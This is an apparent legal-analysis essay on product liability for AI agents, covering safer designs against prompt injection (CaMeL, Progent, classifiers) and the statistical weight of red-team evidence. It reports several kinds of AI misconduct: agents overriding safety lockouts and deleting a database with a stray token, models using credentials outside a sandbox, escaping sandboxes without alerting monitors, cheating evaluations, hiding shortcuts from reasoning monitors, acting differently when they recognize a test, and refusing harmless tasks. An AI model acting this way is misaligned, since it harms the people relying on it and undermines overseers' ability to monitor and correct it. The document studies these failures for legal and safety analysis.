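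A classifier is easier to name as a safer design. It is a separate program that screens what the agent reads or what it is about to do, and a developer can add one without retraining the model. Many classifier scores have been published, but they are often too high because the attacks in most benchmarks never change. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defenses on five models using attacks that adapt after each failure. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, a classifier called PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded 28 percent of the time. A developer that relied on the fixed-attack score may have acted reasonably at the time. If a plaintiff uses that score to prove that a safer design was feasible, the developer's expert will probably cite the adaptive-attack result in response.

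Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do even when it has been fooled, but the evidence on how well they work conflicts. A system called Progent restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. Ma and colleagues found five defenses that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, and only Progent also withstood adaptive attacks. But *INFUSE* adapted Progent to agents that run commands on a computer and found no measurable gain in security. On three of the four models with usable data, the agent's usefulness score fell by 64 to 75 percent. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptation. Each side's expert would have a study to cite, and the judge or jury would have to decide which study's setup was closer to the agent in the case.

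Requiring confirmation before irreversible acts is the simplest alternative to explain to a jury. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Asking him first would probably have prevented this. The best public evidence for a confirmation step is usually that competing products already have one. Evidence of its drawbacks is more likely to be in the developer's own mitigation tests, which a plaintiff may not see until discovery. AgentDojo can't measure whether people read such prompts, because it runs without a human user.

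Isolation separates the part of the agent that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted material. The best-known version is CaMeL, first published in March 2025. Its planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program for the whole job. A second, quarantined model reads web pages and extracts information from them, but it can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in a page can therefore corrupt a piece of information, such as a price, but it can't add a step to the program.

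### A worked example

Suppose a grower uses an agent system to order supplies and control the heating in her greenhouses. A lead agent divides each job among other agents that browse the web, place orders and operate the equipment. One night the system reads a supplier's web page that contains hidden instructions, follows them and turns off the heating, which kills plants worth $20,000. The dead plants are property damage, so the rule against recovering purely financial losses doesn't bar her claim. The developer built the system on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and sold it to her in January 2026.

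Her expert names CaMeL as the alternative. CaMeL was available early enough, since it had been public for more than nine months, although the developer could argue that turning research software into a product takes longer.

To show that CaMeL reduces the risk, the expert cites *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, in which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems where a lead agent delegates work to helpers. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. With no isolation, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1 percent of the time. When every agent ran CaMeL, the rate fell to 0.5 percent. The test dates from October 2026, after the sale, but the design it measured already existed when the sale was made.

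These rates also help show that CaMeL would have prevented this loss. In 1,000 encounters with hidden instructions, about 361 attacks would succeed without CaMeL and about 5 with it. If those 5 would also have succeeded without CaMeL, it would have stopped nearly 99 percent of the attacks that worked on the original agent, which is far above the "more likely than not" standard. A weaker defense that cut the rate from 36 to 20 percent would have stopped only 44 percent of those attacks, so the plaintiff would need further evidence about her own loss.

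She should look for that evidence anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that in every attack that beat CaMeL, the lead agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to a helper, which then treated the text as trustworthy. If the log shows that her heating helper received the supplier's text this way, the average is a poor guide to her case. The best evidence would be a rerun of the same job with CaMeL in place.

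Her last step is to show that the loss of usefulness was acceptable. CaMeL makes an agent less useful because the planner commits to a program before seeing any data. If a web page shows that the job needs an extra step, the agent often can't take it. On tasks with no attack, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 78.4 to 38.1 percent.

CaMeL is worth its cost when

q × ΔA × L > ΔS × v

Here q is the share of tasks in which the agent encounters a hidden instruction, ΔA is the fall in the attack-success rate, L is the loss from a successful attack, ΔS is the fall in the task-success rate, and v is the value of a completed task.

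Suppose the developer's customers together give the agent a million tasks a year, one task in 1,000 exposes it to a hidden instruction, each successful attack costs $20,000, and each completed task is worth $5. CaMeL would then prevent 356 successful attacks a year, saving $7.12 million, but would leave another 403,000 tasks unfinished, at a cost of $2.02 million. On these assumptions, the benefit is about three and a half times the cost, and the plaintiff has a strong case.

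If only one task in 10,000 encounters a hidden instruction, the prevented losses fall to $712,000 while the cost stays at $2.02 million, so the developer has the better argument. The break-even point is about one task in 3,500. AgentDojo doesn't show which assumption is right, because its attack-success rate covers only cases in which the testers planted an attack. An expert would need the developer's logs or a survey of how often real web pages contain such instructions.

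Changing the model also changes the answer. The table keeps the original assumptions and uses the rates that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

| Model | Attack success, without and with CaMeL | Task success, without and with CaMeL | Losses prevented per year | Usefulness lost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% and 0.5% | 78.4% and 38.1% | $7.12 million | $2.02 million |
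| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% and 0.4% | 76.3% and 42.3% | $4.84 million | $1.70 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% and 0.0% | 91.1% and 84.4% | $0.30 million | $0.34 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 86.6% and 73.2% | None measured | $0.67 million |

(Fable 5's task-success rates leave out the harmless tasks that it refused to do, which were more than half of them.)

With GPT-5.5, CaMeL costs $670,000 a year and prevents no measured losses. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that large-scale adaptive testing has broken every frontier model tested. CaMeL would be worth its cost again if a determined attacker could fool an unprotected GPT-5.5 agent more than about 3.4 percent of the time and CaMeL still stopped those attacks.

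The safest design isn't necessarily the best one to propose. Peters-Gill and colleagues also built multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it on any of the five models, but GPT-4.1's task success rate fell further, to 24.7 percent. In the example, moving from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL would save five more crops, worth $100,000, and cost another $670,000 in unfinished tasks. Multi-CaMeL also came out nine months after the sale.

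The grower could win with these figures in California and lose in Texas. In California, the developer would have to prove that the benefits of leaving CaMeL out exceeded the risks, and under the original assumptions the risks were greater. In Texas, the grower would have to prove that CaMeL did not substantially impair the agent's usefulness, and a jury could easily decide that halving the agent's success rate was a substantial impairment.

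Her expert might answer with AssetOpsBench, another benchmark on which Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the agents. It tests work with industrial equipment such as chillers, which is closer to greenhouse heating than office software is. On this benchmark, CaMeL cut GPT-4.1's success rate only from 81.2 to 64.3 percent, which would reduce the cost in the example to $845,000. If the agent worked by clicking on a screen, the developer could reply with the benchmark results in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which adapted CaMeL to that kind of agent and kept at most 57 percent of frontier models' performance.

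The calculation leaves out delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an unprotected agent, which needed 11 to 14 seconds per task. With the paper's own defense, which examines what caused each tool call, tasks took about three times as long as with no defense. A delay of a few minutes probably wouldn't matter in a greenhouse, but it could make a customer-service agent useless.

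It also treats an unfinished task as a small inconvenience. If the agent fails to turn the heating up on a freezing night, the plants die anyway. If one in every 1,500 of the additional failures killed a crop, CaMeL's advantage would disappear. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a related problem on AssetOpsBench, where helpers that couldn't find the requested data sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the lead agent's fixed program continued with the wrong data. The jury must consider the alternative's overall safety, so these failures count against it.

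### Another model as the alternative

The GPT-5.5 agent resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL and completed more tasks than the GPT-4.1 agent. A plaintiff might therefore propose GPT-5.5 as the safer design. This is a reasonable argument against a company that builds agents on other companies' models, if the newer model was on sale in time and the price difference was tolerable. Such a company may need only a few weeks of work to switch models.

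The argument is weaker against the company that made the older model. A lab can't put a rival's model in its own product. It could only have adopted whatever made the rival's model safer, which is often a trade secret. A rival's good score shows that someone could build a safer model, which helps rebut a claim that the risk was unavoidable. It doesn't show what the defendant should have done, and the rival's model may be less safe in other ways.

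Comparing a model with the same developer's newer one avoids the problem of secrecy between rivals but creates a problem of timing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Anthropic tested whether its models would use files or credentials from outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) that testers had deliberately weakened. The older Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

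Suppose an agent built on Mythos 5 uses credentials it shouldn't have and someone gets hurt. If Anthropic sold Mythos 5 before Mythos 5.2 existed, the newer model's scores show only what Anthropic could do later. To present Mythos 5.2 as the safer alternative, the plaintiff would need evidence that the improvement came from a method Anthropic already knew about, or could reasonably have developed, when it sold Mythos 5. Internal training records might contain that evidence. A separate rule often keeps jurors from hearing about improvements made after an injury.

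The timing is less of an obstacle if the developer keeps selling the old model. Once Opus 5.5 was available, a developer offering both would have had an alternative with less than a tenth of the old model's measured failure rate, and a customer who signed up after that could point to it. The position of existing customers is less clear. A ladder leaves the manufacturer's control when it ships, but a model that runs on the developer's servers arguably never does. A plaintiff could argue that the developer supplies the product afresh each time someone uses it. The developer would answer that this rule would force it to withdraw every model as soon as a safer one came out, including models that customers have built their businesses around.

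### When a better score misleads

Another weakness of the Mythos 5.2 result is that some of the improvement might not carry over to customers. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often produced statements of suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its behavior in real use harder to predict.

Google described a clearer example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google used this to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

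The penalty had made the model better at hiding its shortcuts, so anyone monitoring its written reasoning would have caught fewer of those that remained. An expert who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would wrongly conclude that the model had become much safer, and a plaintiff might then propose the penalty as the reasonable alternative design. Barker's opponents raised a similar problem with seat belts, which would protect an operator if the loader rolled over but trap him if he needed to jump.

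Plaintiffs and developers can both make the mistake of relying on how often a model admits misconduct. A plaintiff may cite a lower rate of admitted misconduct as proof that an alternative design was safer, and a developer may cite a low rate as proof that its existing design was safe enough. Either claim is more convincing if the expert also measured what the model did, for example by checking which files it opened.

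A defense may also work as intended but not protect against a different danger. Foerster and colleagues showed that CaMeL stops attackers from adding steps to an agent's plan, but not from misleading the agent about which of the planned steps to take. In their tests, disguised advertisements could lead a screen-operating agent to click on the wrong thing. If the plaintiff's accident happened that way, CaMeL's excellent score against hidden instructions would not be evidence that CaMeL would have prevented it.

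### How different the alternative can be

In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a court-appointed lawyer from a case after he admitted that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal research tool, had invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) note that the lawyer lost his fee and his client had to change lawyers, while nobody took action against Thomson Reuters. They propose an "Architectural Defect Doctrine", under which a company that chooses generative AI for high-stakes legal research would be strictly liable for that choice if a feasible alternative never fabricates anything.

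Such an alternative may not be the same kind of product. A search engine that only displays passages from real cases can't invent a quotation, but it also can't write a summary or compose an answer to a question. Thomson Reuters could argue, as the loader's maker did about outriggers, that the change would turn the product into something else. Twerski and Henderson's approach would favor the company, because it compares versions within a category and doesn't condemn the category itself. In Texas, the plaintiff would also have to show that the alternative was nearly as useful.

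A narrower proposal is more likely to succeed. The tool could still write summaries but use quotation marks only for words it has matched to the original text. This would prevent invented quotations with little loss of usefulness, though the tool could still misdescribe a ruling. The same approach would help with agents. Requiring an agent to ask before overriding a safety lockout would leave most of the product unchanged, whereas a proposal not to build it on a language model would invite the crane objection.

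### Which company controlled the safer design

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models. He said the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

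At least four companies could have made the design safer. Anthropic could have trained the model to stop when it found credentials it hadn't been given. Cursor could have made the agent ask before deleting anything. Railway could have issued tokens with narrower permissions, or delayed deletions so that customers could cancel them. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't reach it and stored a backup elsewhere.

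Section 2(b) covers alternatives that the seller or "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have adopted. In a suit against Cursor, PocketOS could therefore rely on a change that Anthropic should have made to the model. It would have more trouble relying on a change to Railway's tokens, because Railway supplied the system that the agent acted on and no part of the agent itself. (PocketOS would also have to persuade the court that lost data is property damage and not a purely financial loss.)

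Texas law makes similar distinctions. Its definition of a manufacturer includes the designer of a component, which would seem to cover the developers of both the model and the agent if software is a product. A company that only resold the agent would generally not be liable unless it had taken part in the design, altered the product or fallen under another listed exception. If someone sued the reseller anyway, the manufacturer would usually have to cover the reseller's losses.

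Yao would use the agent's log to find the step at which the agent departed from its task, and then consider who controlled that step. For PocketOS, that might be when the agent picked up a token meant for something else. The method separates the model's use of the token from Cursor's failure to interrupt it, although both companies could still have prevented the loss. Under AB 316, a California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously.

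The companies can still blame one another. Anthropic and Cursor might say that a delay on deletions was the obvious precaution, because it works against any agent and doesn't make the agent less capable. Railway might answer that its customers expect a delete command to delete things, and that the unusual danger came from the agent. In the boiler case, the developer would also blame the building-control software, which let a remote program override a safety lockout. That argument would be stronger if the developer had checked before release whether such software usually has its own protection.

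## How much a test result can prove

Both sides in the boiler case will rely on the same test result, four overrides in 50 simulated jobs. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it supports neither over the other.

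Suppose the plaintiff says that the agent overrides locks in 8 percent of jobs and the developer says it does so in one job in 1,000. Four overrides in 50 are more than 900,000 times as probable under the plaintiff's figure, so the developer's is hopeless. But if the developer's figure is 4 percent, the ratio falls to about 2.3. The simulation proves that the overrides weren't a freak event but leaves the true rate quite uncertain. (A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19 percent.)

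### A test with no failures

A developer would rather offer a test in which nothing went wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what such a result is worth. Her formula needs three numbers:

- p_u is the harm rate if the system is unsafe, meaning the share of test prompts that produce a harmful output.
- p_s is the harm rate if the system is acceptably safe.
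- n is the number of prompts, each of which counts as an independent trial.

If the system is unsafe, each prompt has a probability of 1 − p_u of producing no harm, so the probability of getting through all n prompts without a failure is (1 − p_u)^n. For the safe system it is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

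The ratio is always below 1 because the unsafe system is less likely than the safe one to produce a clean result. The lower the ratio, the more a clean result helps the developer.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. With p_u at 0.001 and p_s at 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77, which is hardly evidence at all. The unsafe system would average only about half a failure per run, and 59 percent of the time it would have none. If the harm rates are ten times higher, at 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds that the system is unsafe, and 458 cut them to a tenth. Kaur concludes that people who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected.

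She is much less encouraging about rare harms. She defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result can shift the odds within a feasible budget. If a lab can afford 100,000 trials, finding no harm in any of them can't halve the odds for a harm rarer than about one in 72,000. The hypothetical boiler agent poisoned someone once in 600,000 faults, so no realistic simulation could have shown directly that poisonings were rare enough. The developer could only measure something more common, such as overrides.

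The mathematics is old and simple, as Kaur acknowledges. It comes from a 1983 medical paper about clinical trials in which no patient had the side effect being studied. She assumed the harm rates because labs have published few real ones.

### One bad transcript

Now suppose that one of the 520 prompts produced a harmful output. The likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

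With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, this is 2 × 0.77, or 1.54. The failure is modest evidence that the system is unsafe, but stronger than the evidence of safety that a test with no failures would have given.

The order reverses when failures are more common. Kaur calls the point at which the two results carry equal weight the crossing rate. If r is p_s divided by p_u, it is approximately

p× = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

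For 520 prompts and an r of one half, the crossing rate is 0.00133, or about one in 750. When p_u is above this rate, a test with no failures is more informative than a test with one. When p_u is more than twice the crossing rate, a single failure is evidence for the safer hypothesis. For example, a system that fails 1 percent of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often should fail two or three times, so a single failure fits the second system better.

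The table shows what each result does to the opinion of someone who starts out thinking that the two hypotheses are equally likely.

| Harm rates compared (unsafe and safe) | Probability of "unsafe" after a clean sheet | Probability of "unsafe" after one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
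| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

A defendant with a clean record should therefore argue that the case is about common failures, while a plaintiff with one bad transcript should argue that it is about rare ones. Their experts will spend much of their time arguing about which pair of rates to compare. A company that picks its rates after seeing the results invites suspicion, and Kaur wants labs to commit to their rates before testing.

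The transcript is much stronger evidence when the dispute is about whether the system can do something at all. If testers reproduce a failure with a method that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of the system being capable of it is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20, however rare the failure is. A clean result on another test hardly rebuts that. The single transcript is therefore good evidence of what the developer knew but poor evidence of how often the harm would happen. Kaur warns against comparing the 20 with the 0.77 as if they measured the same thing, which a plaintiff's lawyer will be tempted to do.

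### From odds to "more likely than not"

To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, a juror would have to start with some odds that the system was unsafe and multiply them by the ratio. A juror who started at even odds would, after one failure at Kaur's lower rates, reach odds of 1.54 to 1, or 61 percent, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. If the juror started at one chance in three, the same evidence would bring the probability to 44 percent, and the plaintiff would lose. The usual burden-of-proof instruction doesn't give jurors a starting figure.

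Regulators may reasonably want far more evidence than a civil lawsuit requires. Kaur derives the evidence required from how bad each kind of mistake is. A regulator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 prompts with no harmful response when the harm rate in question is 1 percent, and more than 92,000 when it is one in 10,000. The ordinary civil standard treats mistakes in either direction as about equally bad, so a test too weak to justify a release may still decide a close lawsuit.

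The harm rate is also only one part of what the jury weighs in a negligence case.

### Dangerous in general, or the cause of this injury

Lawyers in toxic chemical cases distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's disease). Courts will need a similar distinction for agents, because safety evaluations mostly address general causation.

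A plaintiff can prove the general danger and still fail to prove causation, as with the weaker defense in the greenhouse example. If an agent causes harm in one job in 1,000 and an acceptable agent would do so in one in 2,000, the probability that the excess danger caused her accident is exactly 50 percent, and without further evidence she loses. In general, this probability is 1 − r, where r is the acceptable agent's rate of harm divided by the actual agent's, so she needs the acceptable agent to be less than half as dangerous. Some courts reason this way about chemicals and look for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk.

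The opposite confusion, which helps defendants, is to treat an excellent score as proof that the agent did not cause the injury. An agent with such a score can still have caused it. If the log shows the agent overriding the lockout an hour before the tenant upstairs collapsed, a 98 percent benchmark score does not disprove causation, though it still bears on whether the release was reasonable. Test results matter more when the log is missing and someone else, such as a building engineer, could have overridden the lockout by hand. The agent's failure rate then helps the jury compare the two possible causes, provided that someone has an equivalent figure for engineers.

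Jurors could also wrongly infer a high failure rate from the injury itself. An agent that handles 300,000 boiler faults a year will eventually hurt someone even if it's very safe.

### Counting the trials

All of this arithmetic depends on n, and n is easy to inflate. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a system that passes one version will probably pass the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 50 boiler jobs were five scenarios with ten versions each, and ρ was 0.1, they provided about as much evidence as 26 independent jobs.

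Red teaming by a skilled person needs different treatment because a tester who tries a hundred approaches, each informed by the last, has run only one trial. That trial can still be strong evidence. If a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, its failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If it would instead succeed against 85 percent of safe systems, its failure divides those odds by only 1.5, and even five independent failures would give a jury slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

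A lab can check whether its red-team campaign would detect a problem by running it on a model known to have that problem. For the boiler agent, that could be a version deliberately trained to override locks. Kaur reports that labs routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. A plaintiff facing a red-team report that found no problems should ask for that detection rate first.

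Published results often omit the counts needed to calculate a harm rate. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so outsiders can't calculate how often a user would have received one. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from several labs and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

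Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent if the runs were independent. Even the low end is too high to call the behavior a fluke. But the runs were part of a hacking exercise with internet access, so they don't establish a rate for ordinary office work.

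Lawyers can also get very different rates by changing the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The company later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which brings the rate to one in 120 million. In most of the extra transcripts, the model may have had no chance to break into anything, so the second rate is weak evidence of how often it does so when it has the chance. An expert should count only the runs in which the harm was possible.

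### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a system to misbehave. A plaintiff would like to use a rival developer's lower rate to argue that the rival was more careful than the defendant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are "apples-to-oranges" or use measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to.

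The number of attempts can greatly change how often an attacker succeeds against the same system. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who gets one attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, while one who gets 50 independent attempts succeeds at least once 64 percent of the time. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews research that found the rate also changes with the model's settings and the prompt template. Researchers have not agreed on how to decide whether an attack succeeded, such as whether it is enough that the model began to answer a request for a bomb recipe or whether the recipe must work. Benchmarks such as HarmBench use one fixed judge, which makes scores within the benchmark easier to compare with each other but not with scores from elsewhere.

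Two tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 produced figures that sound similar but measure different things. Anthropic's sandbox test measured how often the model went outside its limits, which it did in 3.1 percent of scenarios. AISI measured how often a pre-release version, with its safeguards off, succeeded when researchers had it try to escape simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that watched its actions, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

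AISI's 45 percent figure also excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16 percent of the time. A plaintiff will cite the 45 percent figure, while the developer will cite 16 percent or, with less justification, 3.1 percent.

The sound way to compare two agents is to run the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same grader. An expert who only compares figures from two system cards is easy to challenge on cross-examination, and the court may exclude the opinion under Rule 702.

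### From the test to the building

Even when the results are counted carefully, a test shows only how an agent performs under the test's conditions. Kaur expresses this mathematically: without some assumption linking test tasks to real ones, zero failures in the test place no upper limit on the failure rate in use. An agent might handle every simulated lockout correctly only because none involved a blocked flue.

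She also compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The benchmarks imitate attackers and the real questions came from ordinary users, so this result is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems. Kaur accepts that the benchmarks may resemble real attacks quite closely, and she knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against. The comparison should be easier for the boiler agent, since a property company has records of real faults that an expert could check the 50 jobs against.

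When benchmark tasks are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can pass by having learned the answers. Training can also teach a model to do well on a type of test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the alignment benchmarks that AI companies report. Rewording the tasks or writing new ones is a useful check, because a large drop in the score suggests that the model had learned the test.

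Agents can also cheat during a test. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may miss some cases. If an agent passes by cheating, its score overstates what it can do without cheating, and a deployer who relied on that score may have trusted the agent with work it couldn't handle.

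A test can overstate or understate the risk of a deployed agent if the agent's tools and settings differ from those tested. Researchers often turn off a model's safeguards to see what it could do without them, as AISI did with Mythos 5. The developer can fairly object that customers buy the version with safeguards. But a deployer may give an agent more power than any tester did. If the simulated agent could only request an override and the property company's agent could perform one, a good score in the simulation is weak evidence of how the company's agent would behave in the building.

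A test result also depends on how accurately the test is graded. Labs often use a second model as the grader because reading thousands of transcripts would take people too long. If one output in 1,000 is truly harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. A plaintiff who counts all eleven as failures will overstate the failure rate about elevenfold. A grader that misses real failures will make the system look safer than it is. Either side can check for both kinds of error by having people read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others.

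### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. 凤凰网 reported that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than AISI expected.

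The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to showing this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model reviewed evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or even in which direction.

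In the worst case, a clean record would prove very little. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts and compares an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 percent to a safe one with a rate of half a percent. If the tested model gives no harmful responses, the unsafe hypothesis becomes about 14 times less likely relative to the safe one. But if either kind of model would recognize 96 percent of the prompts as tests and behave perfectly on those, only the other 4 percent provide evidence, and the factor of 14 shrinks to 1.1. If recognizing the test makes no difference to behavior, the factor stays at 14. Nobody has established where real models fall between these extremes, so the developer's expert would need to show that the agent behaves the same way when it has no reason to suspect a test.

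In AISI's tests, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the difference comes from improved training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A plaintiff who offers a newer model as the safer alternative would have to argue that it comes from training.

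Developers can use the same research to explain away failures. The boiler developer might argue that its agent overrode the four locks because it recognized a simulation in which nobody could get hurt. The plaintiff can rightly reply that an agent that takes dangerous actions whenever it thinks the situation is artificial is still dangerous, because it can be wrong. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

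### An outside review of a lab's evidence

Outside experts have already examined one developer's safety case as a skeptical expert witness might. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals that nobody intended. It acknowledged weak points, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

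If someone sued Anthropic over an agent, its lawyers would quote the agreement about the overall risk. They could add that the review was brief, relied only on the internal version of the report, and concerned catastrophes rather than ordinary accidents. The plaintiff would quote the criticism as proof that Anthropic had been warned about the gaps in its testing, at least for anything it sold after October. She could also point out that limited capabilities don't rule out harm like hers, since an agent doesn't need to be very capable to override a boiler lock.

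Both sides would argue about the review's independence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, which might make the favorable parts less convincing. But METR says there were no redactions and none of its conclusions changed before publication. It is also hard for a company to dismiss criticism as hostile if it could have blocked that criticism and didn't.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A plaintiff could present this change as an admission that the earlier tests had been falsely reassuring. Anthropic would say that a careful developer should revise its rating after such incidents.

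The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A plaintiff can't take such examples into account until a developer hands over the internal version of its report.

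## Discovery, privilege and evidence of later fixes

Suppose the testers in the boiler case described the 50 simulated jobs in an internal red-team report and recommended releasing the version that asked a human first. The injured woman's lawyers can obtain this report in discovery, even though they have never heard of it, unless the developer has a legal ground for withholding it.

### Preserving and requesting the report

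In federal court, a developer must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Here, that would probably be when it learned that its agent might have caused a poisoning. Its lawyers should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* warns that AI logs may be on systems that delete them quickly by default. A hold that covers only email could therefore miss the red-team transcripts.

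Preservation orders can be very broad. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete (Subject to Inquiry, 2026, *New Frontiers in Spoliation*). The order covered even private chats. The judge ended this duty for most new logs in October, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). A lawsuit over a single poisoning would hardly justify such a broad order.

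After filing suit, the injured woman's lawyers can send the developer a written request for documents. They can ask for every test of how the agent handles safety controls, even if they don't know the report's title. They will also want records of the agent's real jobs, and the developer may object that there are too many to hand over.

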